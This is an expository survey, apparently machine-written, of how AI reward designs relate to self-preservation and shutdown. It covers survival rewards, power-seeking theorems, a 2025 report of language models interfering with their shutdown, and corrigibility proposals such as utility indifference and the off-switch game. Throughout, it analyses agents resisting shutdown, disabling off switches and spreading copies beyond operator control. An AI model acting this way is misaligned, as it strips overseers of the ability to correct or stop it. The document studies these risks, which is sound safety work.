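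This is a theory of animal behaviour, though in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also recommend it for autonomous robots. Its main theorem states that an animal that maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoint. Suppose an animal with a drive of 4 can return to 0 in one step, or can let its drive rise to a dangerous 9 and then return to 0. Without discounting, both routes earn a reward of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route still earns 4, but the detour earns −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable.

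The reward formula has no term for death. If a starving animal can find no food and its drive rises by 1 at every step, its reward is −1 per step. Under the usual convention that a run earns zero reward after it ends, dying at once would score higher than staying alive. The Crafter agent that walked into lava faced much the same incentive. To prevent this, a designer has to choose a drive value for the dead state.

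In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) made the probability of survival the objective. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the agent's chance of being alive at the next one. If those chances are 0.9 and 0.8 over two steps, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.22. They add up to −0.33, the logarithm of 0.72, which is the chance of surviving both steps.

These rewards are never positive, which would normally give an agent a reason to end its run. Yoshida's formula avoids this problem by adding up rewards over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has died. If a programmer stopped the sum at death, the problem would return. A single step with a 1 per cent chance of survival has a reward of −4.6, while a hundred steps with a 90 per cent chance each have a total reward of −10.5, so the agent would score higher by dying quickly.

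### The case for mortal machines

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, combine homeostasis and empowerment to argue for designing agents whose sensors, motors and programs can be damaged, and which face terminal states that no reset can undo. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) calls such a body's vulnerability circular, because damage makes it harder for the agent to look after itself.

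According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, a mortal agent that wants to last must keep its options open over a long time, in conditions it cannot foresee. Habits learned for one task will not be enough. The agent needs a model of cause and effect that includes how its own body works. Such a model is also useful in new situations.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent has a reason to care for helpful partners, because other agents can widen or narrow its options. They expect that it may come to treat reliable partners as an extension of itself and so protect them.

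They cite simulations that support parts of this. One group of agents sought as much variety as possible in their future actions and states. Death allows no variety, so the agents avoided it even though they got no reward for surviving. They went straight to food when their energy was low and behaved more freely at other times.

The evidence on care is less favourable. In another experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe, two agents had to maintain their bodies to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the designers had made the partner's deviation from its setpoint part of the agent's own drive, not when it could merely observe the partner's condition. The shared danger of death was therefore not enough to produce care in that experiment.

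### When accepting shutdown counts as failure

The main objection to these designs is that they reward self-preservation. An agent that permits its permanent shutdown gives up all its future empowerment, and if its objective is to stay alive, it fails. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share priorities with people.

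They do not test this reply, and another part of their argument counts against it. They hope mortal agents will be wary of irreversible actions, which would protect people from reckless gambles. But they also describe entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, so a mortal agent with this caution would be most wary of its own permanent shutdown.

*SurvAIval* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, instead penalises an agent for preventing, delaying or reversing its own shutdown when shutdown would serve the person in charge. It rates the severity of this fault from 0 to 3. If the on-off machine faces a 50 per cent chance of shutdown and disables the switch, its empowerment rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, but its *SurvAIval* result gets worse. Both results are correct, because the machine has gained control by misbehaving. A designer has to choose between the measures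 only when deciding what the machine should aim for.

Another reply applies the mathematics of empowerment to people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates the empowerment of a person beside a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment. An operator with a working switch can set the machine's next state to "on" or "off", which gives the operator 1 bit of empowerment. If the machine blocks the switch, the operator has 0 bits, so resisting shutdown now lowers the score.

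Over longer periods the calculation is less clear. A robot that opens doors for its owner gives the owner options that disappear when it is switched off, so it might have a reason to talk the owner out of doing so. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) identifies other gaps in plain empowerment, which does not account for the limits of human reasoning and has no rule for combining the interests of several people. The paper proposes a broader objective based on human power, which is meant to produce corrigibility without a separate rule.

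### Survival of a lineage, a group or a task

A measure could also test whether something larger than the individual survives, such as its lineage. Natural selection works on lineages, but an animal can hardly plan for them. The forum essay *What/who would you like to become in a thousand subjective years?* estimates that humans reproduce about 10¹¹ neural clock cycles after birth. It argues that this is too far ahead for a brain to optimise for reproduction directly, and that a drive for empowerment serves as a substitute.

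For machines, a lineage might be a series of versions. An old version that lets a better one replace it would then lose nothing. But this standard also rewards making copies. If an operator has a 50 per cent chance of finding and switching off each copy, a single copy survives half the time, while at least one of ten independent copies survives 99.9 per cent of the time. An agent that spread beyond its operator's control would score very well.

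A survival measure needs a rule for when a group counts as surviving. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition of empowerment for one agent does not extend directly to several that interact, and the same difficulty arises with survival. Suppose two robots share a battery that lasts ten hours with both running or twenty with one. One robot should switch itself off at once if the group survives while any member runs, but neither should if the group survives only while both run.

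Testing whether the task survives, even if the agent doesn't, fits best with what people want from machines. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that an agent which gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects, but that it is a mistake for the agent to treat human intervention as one more setback. A library robot judged by whether the books reach the shelves could accept replacement by a faster robot.

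| What has to last | A better machine replaces this one | People switch off every machine for good |
|---|---|---|
| This machine | failure | failure |
| Its lineage | no failure if the new machine counts as a descendant | failure |
| A group of machines | no failure if the group accepts the newcomer | failure |
| A group of machines and people | no failure | no failure if the people can carry on |
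| The task | no failure if the new machine continues it | failure unless people finish it |

Each of the broader standards can allow an individual machine to be replaced, but most still count it as failure when people end the whole project. The exception is the mixed group, provided its survival doesn't depend on any machine. Cancellation is a particular problem for the task standard, because a robot judged by the survival of its task has a reason to keep shelving books after the library no longer wants them shelved. If the designer defined the task as shelving books for as long as the library wants it done, the robot could stop without failing, but the measure would no longer require the shelving to survive.

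## Does being capable imply resisting shutdown, whatever the goal?

Scoring an agent by its survival gives it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent can also have a reason to resist because staying active helps it achieve some other goal, which is called instrumental self-preservation. If nearly every goal gives an agent this reason, capable agents will tend to protect themselves even when neither their goal nor the test of their intelligence includes survival.

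Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that it does. The paper describes self-protection as a "drive", meaning a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, uses a chess robot as its example. The robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It can't play chess once it is turned off, so letting someone turn it off has very low utility by its own standard.

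The argument assumes that the robot behaves roughly like a maximiser of expected utility, however it works inside. Omohundro defends this assumption by pointing out that other agents waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and never be better off. A system that can improve itself has a reason to remove such faults.

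The chess robot would lose a lot by switching off because there is always another game to play, whereas a robot whose goal was to obey its operators might lose nothing. Ring and Orseau's proof that a reward-seeker can act exactly like a survival agent also covers only a special case. Saying that "almost every" goal leads to self-protection requires a way to count goals.

### Four end states

Turner and colleagues found a way to count goals. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent can see which state it is in, and its actions determine the next state, possibly with some chance involved. The researchers keep the states and the effects of actions fixed and vary the rewards, so each assignment of rewards to states is a different goal.

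Suppose a robot must choose to stay permanently in the library, the workshop, the garden or a state called Off. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties are impossible, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Off is therefore best one time in four, and the robot avoids shutdown the other three times. It usually avoids shutdown only because there are three other options. With a hundred end states, Off would be best one time in a hundred.

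A version of the argument works without random draws. Suppose the rewards are 4 for Off, 3 for the library, 2 for the workshop and 1 for the garden, so the robot prefers shutdown. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four states, six give Off the 4 and 18 give it to another state. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. They say a preference holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

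The proof pairs each goal that favours shutdown with one that doesn't. If Off is best under a goal, swapping Off's reward with the library's produces a goal under which the library is best. Different goals have different partners under this swap, so the goals that favour shutdown can never outnumber the rest. Swapping Off's reward with the workshop's or the garden's instead gives each goal that favours shutdown two more partners, which is why the ratio is three to one.

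Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A hallway that leads to the other three states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In this sense, an agent that avoids shutdown seeks power.

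However, seeking power is not always the better choice. In one of their examples, one route leads to three end states and has a power of 3/4, while another leads more directly to two of the same states and has a power of 2/3. The route with more power is best for only one goal in three, because it takes longer to reach the two states that both routes lead to.

Their result about shutdown is that agents that maximise their average reward tend not to end up in any particular end state. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If one keeps the game's rules but replaces its score with arbitrary rewards, most of the resulting goals favour avoiding the ghosts, because a captured player can only remain on the "game over" screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

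### Discounting, sampling and skill

An agent that maximises average reward doesn't care what happens on the way to its final state. With a discount factor below 1, the journey matters too. Suppose the robot can enter Off immediately, or spend one step in the hallway and then choose one of the other three states. Let r be Off's reward, h the hallway's and M the highest of the other three. Multiplying both values by 1 − γ, the robot compares

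r with (1 − γ)h + γM

If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that r is greater than a number x is 1 − x. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of M is 3/4, so Off is best with probability 1/2 − γ/4. This is 50 per cent if γ is 0, 27.5 per cent if γ is 0.9, and close to 25 per cent if γ is 0.99. If the hallway took 20 steps, with a separate reward at each, Off would be best 47 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9. An agent that looks only a short way ahead has little reason to stay on for distant options. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires the paths through one part of the world to match those through another step by step.

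The result also depends on drawing the reward for Off in the same way as the others. In ordinary reinforcement learning and in AIXI, the reward after the end is fixed at zero. With four end states and a robot that maximises average reward, the difference is large:

| Reward for Off | Rewards for the other three states | How often Off is best |
|---|---|---|
| drawn like the others | any one distribution without ties | 1 in 4 |
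| always 0 | uniform between 0 and 1 | never |
| always 0 | uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 in 8 |
| always 0 | uniform between −1 and 0 | always |

In the last three rows, Off's reward has to stay at 0, so it can't be swapped with another state's reward. The range of rewards then determines the result, as Martin and colleagues found for AIXI.

Skill matters because an option is useful only to an agent that can reach it. Suppose the robot knows that if it stays on, it will enter one of the three rooms at random. Staying on is then worth the average of the three rewards instead of the highest, so Off is best half the time and the robot is no longer biased against shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where the right branch leads to three end states and the left branch to two. On the right, however, only two of an astronomically large number of actions lead to two of those states. An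 agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find them, so in practice the left branch gives it more power.

An agent doesn't have to be optimal for the bias to appear. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six settings without optimising anything. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

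In the example with four end states, a robot that settles for any state with a good enough reward, choosing at random if several qualify, ends up in Off one time in four. So does a robot that seeks the lowest reward. This bias towards staying on arises because the goal can steer the agent to many different outcomes, most of which require it to stay on. The blundering robot doesn't have the bias because its goal can steer it only towards Off or the hallway, not towards a particular room. More capable agents can usually reach more outcomes, which is the best reason to expect self-preservation to grow with capability. But the theorem wouldn't apply to a capable agent whose response to a shutdown command didn't depend on its goal.

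### Does survival leave more choices?

These theorems show which actions are best for most goals in a given set. To predict that a real agent will resist shutdown, one must also assume that staying on would give it more choices, that its goal can be treated as a random draw from that set, and that it will pursue what is useful despite the drawbacks.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she would try to survive. No possible world is more likely than another to satisfy her, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. If she makes a single choice between two acts, with no choices afterwards, she is therefore equally likely to prefer either, including when the choice is between accepting shutdown and preventing it.

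Gallow agrees that random desires favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she passes up the first with probability 9/10, because that is the chance that one of the other nine is better. But Gallow argues that favouring acts that allow more choices is different from favouring survival.

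The paper's example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans: stop at once, after one round, and so on up to ten. Ten of the eleven begin with a round of roulette, so if all the plans are equally likely, Sia will probably play. Playing a round can leave more possible choices open than the safe option does, even though it may kill her.

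This conclusion assumes that Sia can care about how an outcome came about. Gallow treats surviving three rounds and never playing as different outcomes, and Sia may prefer either. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would be equally likely to take the safe option or to play. Gallow defends the distinction by arguing that real agents can have preferences about what they do as well as about the result. Sia might want to calculate digits of π without interruption, even if an interruption would make her safer.

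Gallow finds that random desires often favour preserving those desires, which may lead Sia to resist a shutdown meant to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the claim that survival leaves more options. In its model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over final outcomes. A dead agent can only do nothing. A living agent can also do nothing and get the same outcome, but it usually has other options as well, so it usually has more power.

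From this, Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival if survival offers a strictly larger set of prospects. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses survival with probability 1, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. It will then also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain the extra power. These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but they don't require discounted rewards or endless runs.

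The argument works only if a living agent that does nothing has the same effect as a dead one, which Tarsney calls an idealisation. An agent that defies its operators and then does nothing produces a different outcome from one that obeys, because the operators know of the defiance and may respond. An agent that wants its operators to remain in control can get what it wants only by accepting shutdown, so resisting does not give it every option that shutdown offers.

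Tarsney also proves a limit on what we can predict from power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets 1/2 rather than 1/3. To predict which position random agents will tend to prefer, we have to know whether they are easy or hard to please. Tarsney thinks that power is a better guide to what agents will do if they have a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any goal would benefit from it. It may be a poor guide in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and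 has other downsides.

### From useful to likely

The drawbacks of resisting shutdown matter even if survival is useful. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help with most people's aims, yet few people try to become one, because it would take time and they might fail. To add a drawback to the example with four end states, suppose that avoiding shutdown reduces every later reward by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Off is then best about half the time, and the bias against shutdown is gone. A single reduction of the same size would hardly matter to an agent that maximised its average reward.

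In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step. To claim that survival promotes most goals, one must first say what promoting a goal means, such as raising the probability of achieving it.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, has criticised the theorems in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading ones, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the work of Turner and colleagues in detail. The later paper mainly disputes the broader claim that artificial agents will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems leave the most important step unsupported, because an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to do that. This objection does not affect the result about shutdown itself, but two others do.

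One objection concerns how to count outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where nothing it does affects anyone. In the four-state example, replacing Off with nine dream states makes a dream state best nine times out of twelve. By the theorem's logic, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland.

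If that prediction is right, designers have an easy remedy for resistance to shutdown. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between one dream and another, in which case counting states is not a reliable way to predict behaviour. Assigning similar rewards to similar states, rather than independent ones, seems right, but the modeller then has to decide which outcomes an agent would treat as different, which already involves assumptions about its goals.

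Thorstad's other objection is that we may learn nothing about an agent by rearranging its goal. An agent acts on the goal it has, so the other 23 ways of assigning its four rewards matter only if it could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these acts would make him prefer robbery, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, without making him more likely to commit one.

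Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How much the objection matters depends on how often designers succeed. If nine agents in ten get a goal that favours accepting shutdown, and the tenth gets random rewards for the four end states, 7.5 per cent of agents will avoid shutdown, compared with 75 per cent if all of them got random rewards.

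### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramár had already examined the link between training and random goals in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Training shows how an agent behaves only in the situations it covers, and many goals may fit the same rewards in those situations. The agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

Krakovna and Kramár show how to turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, without changing any reward the agent received in training. They swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for another state that the agent can visit repeatedly. In their setting, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so repeated visits to the other state can be worth more.

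This requires a high discount factor. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while after the swap the other state gives a reward of 1 every ten steps, starting ten steps from now. Carrying on is worth γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + …, or γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.933.

The swap answers part of Thorstad's objection, because both goals fit everything the agent experienced in training. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't rule out resistance later. But two goals that fit the evidence equally well may not be equally likely results of training. A person who has never had the chance to rob anyone has a record that fits both honesty and dishonesty, but we don't usually consider the two equally likely. Using the theorem to predict whether an agent will resist shutdown would require knowing which goals its training method tends to produce.

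### Averaging over environments

In the Legg–Hutter measure, the environment's program sets the rewards, so a sum over environments is also a sum over goals. Even so, averaging over environments and averaging over goals do not in general have the same effect on self-preservation. The reasons given here come from analysis of the definitions, not from published theorems.

Turner and colleagues find a separate best policy for each goal, whereas the measure scores one policy across all of them. Suppose environments have equal weights, the four end states carry rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees all four rewards in its first observation. Always choosing Off then scores 0.50 on average, choosing the best of the other three scores 0.75, and choosing the best of all four scores 0.80. Always refusing shutdown is therefore better than always accepting it, but the best policy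 still accepts a quarter of the time. If the agent learns nothing about the rewards in advance, it has no reason to prefer any end state, and every policy scores 0.50.

The Legg–Hutter measure also treats destruction differently from other outcomes. Swapping rewards requires an environment where Off earns a high reward. The measure includes such environments, but the agent in them is still receiving rewards and so has not been destroyed. Destruction always counts as zero, the lowest reward in the 2007 measure, so it fares worse under that measure than in the one-in-four count.

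Finally, simplicity weights are not symmetric. Suppose a short program rewards only Off, and three variants, each rewarding a different state, are two bits longer. Each variant has a quarter of the original's weight, so the three together have three quarters of it. An average dominated by these four environments would favour shutdown, although only one of them rewards it.

The effect is larger when there are many end states. If there are 1,000 and all goals have equal weight, the goals that reward a single state other than Off together outweigh the goal that rewards Off by 999 to 1. But specifying one state out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. If the reference machine can refer to Off without those ten bits, each of the other programs has about 1/1,024 of the weight of the program that rewards Off. Together the 999 have about 98 per cent of its weight, so their advantage in numbers is gone.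 If specifying Off also takes ten bits, the ratio is 999 to 1 again.

Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines don't settle whether capable agents resist shutdown whatever their goal, because they pair each environment with one where every reward has the opposite sign, not one where two states swap rewards. Averaging over environments can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the bias against shutdown, depending on the reward range and the reference machine.

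### Tests of language models

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that several language models sometimes interfered with a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished a task, in some cases despite an instruction to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to unclear instructions rather than self-preservation, and found that the models they tested stopped interfering when the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority over the task. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model, so the cause remains in dispute.

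## Can shutdown be made to cost an agent nothing?

An agent that pursues a goal resists shutdown because it expects to lose something by stopping. A designer can try to remove that loss by compensating the agent, leaving the interruption out of what it learns, or giving it a reason to think the operator may be right.

### What a corrigible agent has to do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Such a system should at least tolerate being altered or turned off, and it should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or report the fault. Any new agents it builds should also be corrigible.

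They then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button, and make five demands:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these demands. Suppose a library robot can get a reward of 10 by shelving books, expects its operator to press the shutdown button with probability 0.3, and gets a reward of c if it shuts down after a press. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 7 + 0.3c. If it blocks the button, it takes a penalty of 1 and gets 9, so it blocks the button when c is below about 6.7. When c is above 10, the robot does better by misbehaving until the operator presses the button.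 The safe range shrinks as the penalty for blocking gets smaller. With a penalty of 0.1, c has to be between about 9.7 and 10, and a robot that discovers a way to get 50 will again do better by blocking the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a more general theorem, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley. Under its conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it to be pressed. Some researchers accept the second result and propose agents that prefer to be shut down, while others propose agents that compare only runs of equal length.

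### Compensation for lost utility

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that an agent should receive, on shutting down, whatever it would have expected to get by carrying on. This is called utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[ U_N | not pressed, a ] − E[ U_S | pressed, a ]

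Here U_N is the normal goal, U_S rewards a proper shutdown, and a is the agent's action before it learns whether the button was pressed. The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

If the library robot expects 10 from shelving and 1 from shutting down, f is 9, and the robot gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If blocking the button would reduce its total by 1, to 9, it doesn't block it. It would not give up even a tiny amount of reward to change the chance of a press. If it comes to expect 50 from shelving, f rises to 49. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is fixed. If f is fixed at 9, the robot does better by shutting down (1 + 9) than by ignoring the command (0 + 9).

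But the same correction removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is writing software for a conveyor belt, and adding a stop function would lower its utility by 0.01. Without the stop function, the belt would keep running after a press, and U_S would be −100 instead of 1. The correction would then rise from 9 to 110, so the robot would still get 10 if somebody pressed the button. With the stop function it would get 9.99 either way, so it leaves the stop function out. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the correction would cancel that too. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until the button is pressed will not give up any utility to prepare for the press.

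The correction has a similar weakness, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point this out in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and suggest making the compensation slightly too generous, so that the agent has a reason to keep the correction.

Another failure comes from the condition "not pressed" in the formula. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after a press too, so it expects 10 if it builds the arm. It therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the coin is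 still as likely to land tails and the agent will be shut down whenever it does. By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle a device that pressed the button after heads.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. If the agent were compensated after tails with what it would have received had the arm not pressed the button, the compensation would be 0, and building the arm would be worth only 5. They think the lack of upkeep is harder to fix.

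Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, addresses the upkeep problem with a safety layer that agents have an incentive to protect. The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and Holtman acknowledges that a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. *Human Control* (2023) instead works out when utility indifference is enough. Among other conditions, the human must be vigilant, and the agent must still be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, an assumption that excludes the conveyor belt case.

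The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that compensates the agent with the utility it would expect once it has already reached the button. The agent may still take a route that avoids the button, and whether it does can depend on a slight difference in utility between routes.

### Interruptions as changes of policy

Compensation works on an agent that plans with known probabilities, but an agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions because they have reduced its reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going out therefore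 brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in, although its designers considered the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. While interrupted, the agent follows a policy that the operator imposes, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy eventually performs as well as the best policy would if nobody ever interrupted it again. As in asymptotic optimality, they compare the two policies from the situations the agent actually reaches.

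In their example, with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or take a route through a second state for a reward of 1 per step, worth 2. Interruptions in the second state force it to take an action with a reward of 0. If they occur at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive then stays where it is, but a safely interruptible one keeps taking the route.

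Whether an agent learns to do this depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that use bootstrapping to estimate each action's value in each state, but with different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimate for the next action actually taken)

Suppose the agent takes the route and is then interrupted. With accurate estimates, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the best action in the second state even though the agent had to take another. Sarsa uses the imposed action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a future worth at most 2. The value of that action is therefore at most 1, and the target is at most 1.5. If half the visits end in an interruption, Sarsa's average target is at most 1.75, so the agent learns to prefer staying put, which is worth 1.8.

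Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that plain Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safe if, after an interruption, its target uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed action. Kim and Lee's universal agent AIQI also learns the value of the policy it is actually following, so it would presumably have the same problem as Sarsa unless someone corrected the rewards it learns from.

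The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They therefore cover a robot that its operator stops and restarts, but not one that is switched off for good. Interruptions also must not prevent the agent from trying every action, so the chance that pressing the button works has to start below 1 and rise towards 1 over time.

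Among universal agents, Orseau and Armstrong rule out AIXI because it may stop exploring too early, and instead use an agent by Lattimore and Hutter. This agent finds the first environment on a list that is consistent with its history and follows the best policy for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts more frequent because interruptions will cut some of them short. They prove that the agent is safely interruptible, in the weaker sense of asymptotic optimality, in every deterministic computable environment. The proof holds when the button works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is about 93 per cent after a million steps if the logarithm is natural.

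Orseau and Armstrong present this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It shows that an agent can learn to act well in a vast range of worlds without learning to avoid interruptions. But the weaker standard allows occasional resistance, and, as with any form of asymptotic optimality, an agent can meet it even after an interruption ruins its prospects.

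### The off-switch game

Indifference gives an agent no reason to resist the operator, but also no reason to seek the operator's judgment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a reason to seek it. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

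Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action only if it is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The switch is valuable because the human's decision carries information. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

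People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 14q, which is still better than switching off as long as q is below 43 per cent. A robot that is more confident in the action tolerates much less error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
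| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is sure of its goal therefore defers only to a human who never errs. This is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot may be just as sure of its goal when that goal is wrong.

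Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would lead it to worse decisions. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.95 and the human errs 20 per cent of the time. Acting is then worth 8.5 on average and waiting 7.4. A robot programmed to put the probability at 0.6 would wait, losing an average of 1.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in their simulations that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

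The robot's uncertainty also has to cover the mistake that the human wants to correct. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4.6. If the robot could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good and then decide, it would get 6, so it would do this if the whole procedure reduced its payoff by less than 1.4. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a serious limit on the approach. It conjectures that real systems usually treat their goals as settled, but concedes that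 rewarding deference in training might make agents defer reliably.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) relies on learned rewards instead of built-in uncertainty. Its agent chooses at each step between acting alone and asking for oversight. The off-switch game is a special case with only one decision. Whether the agent acts or is switched off, it then enters an absorbing state with zero reward.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

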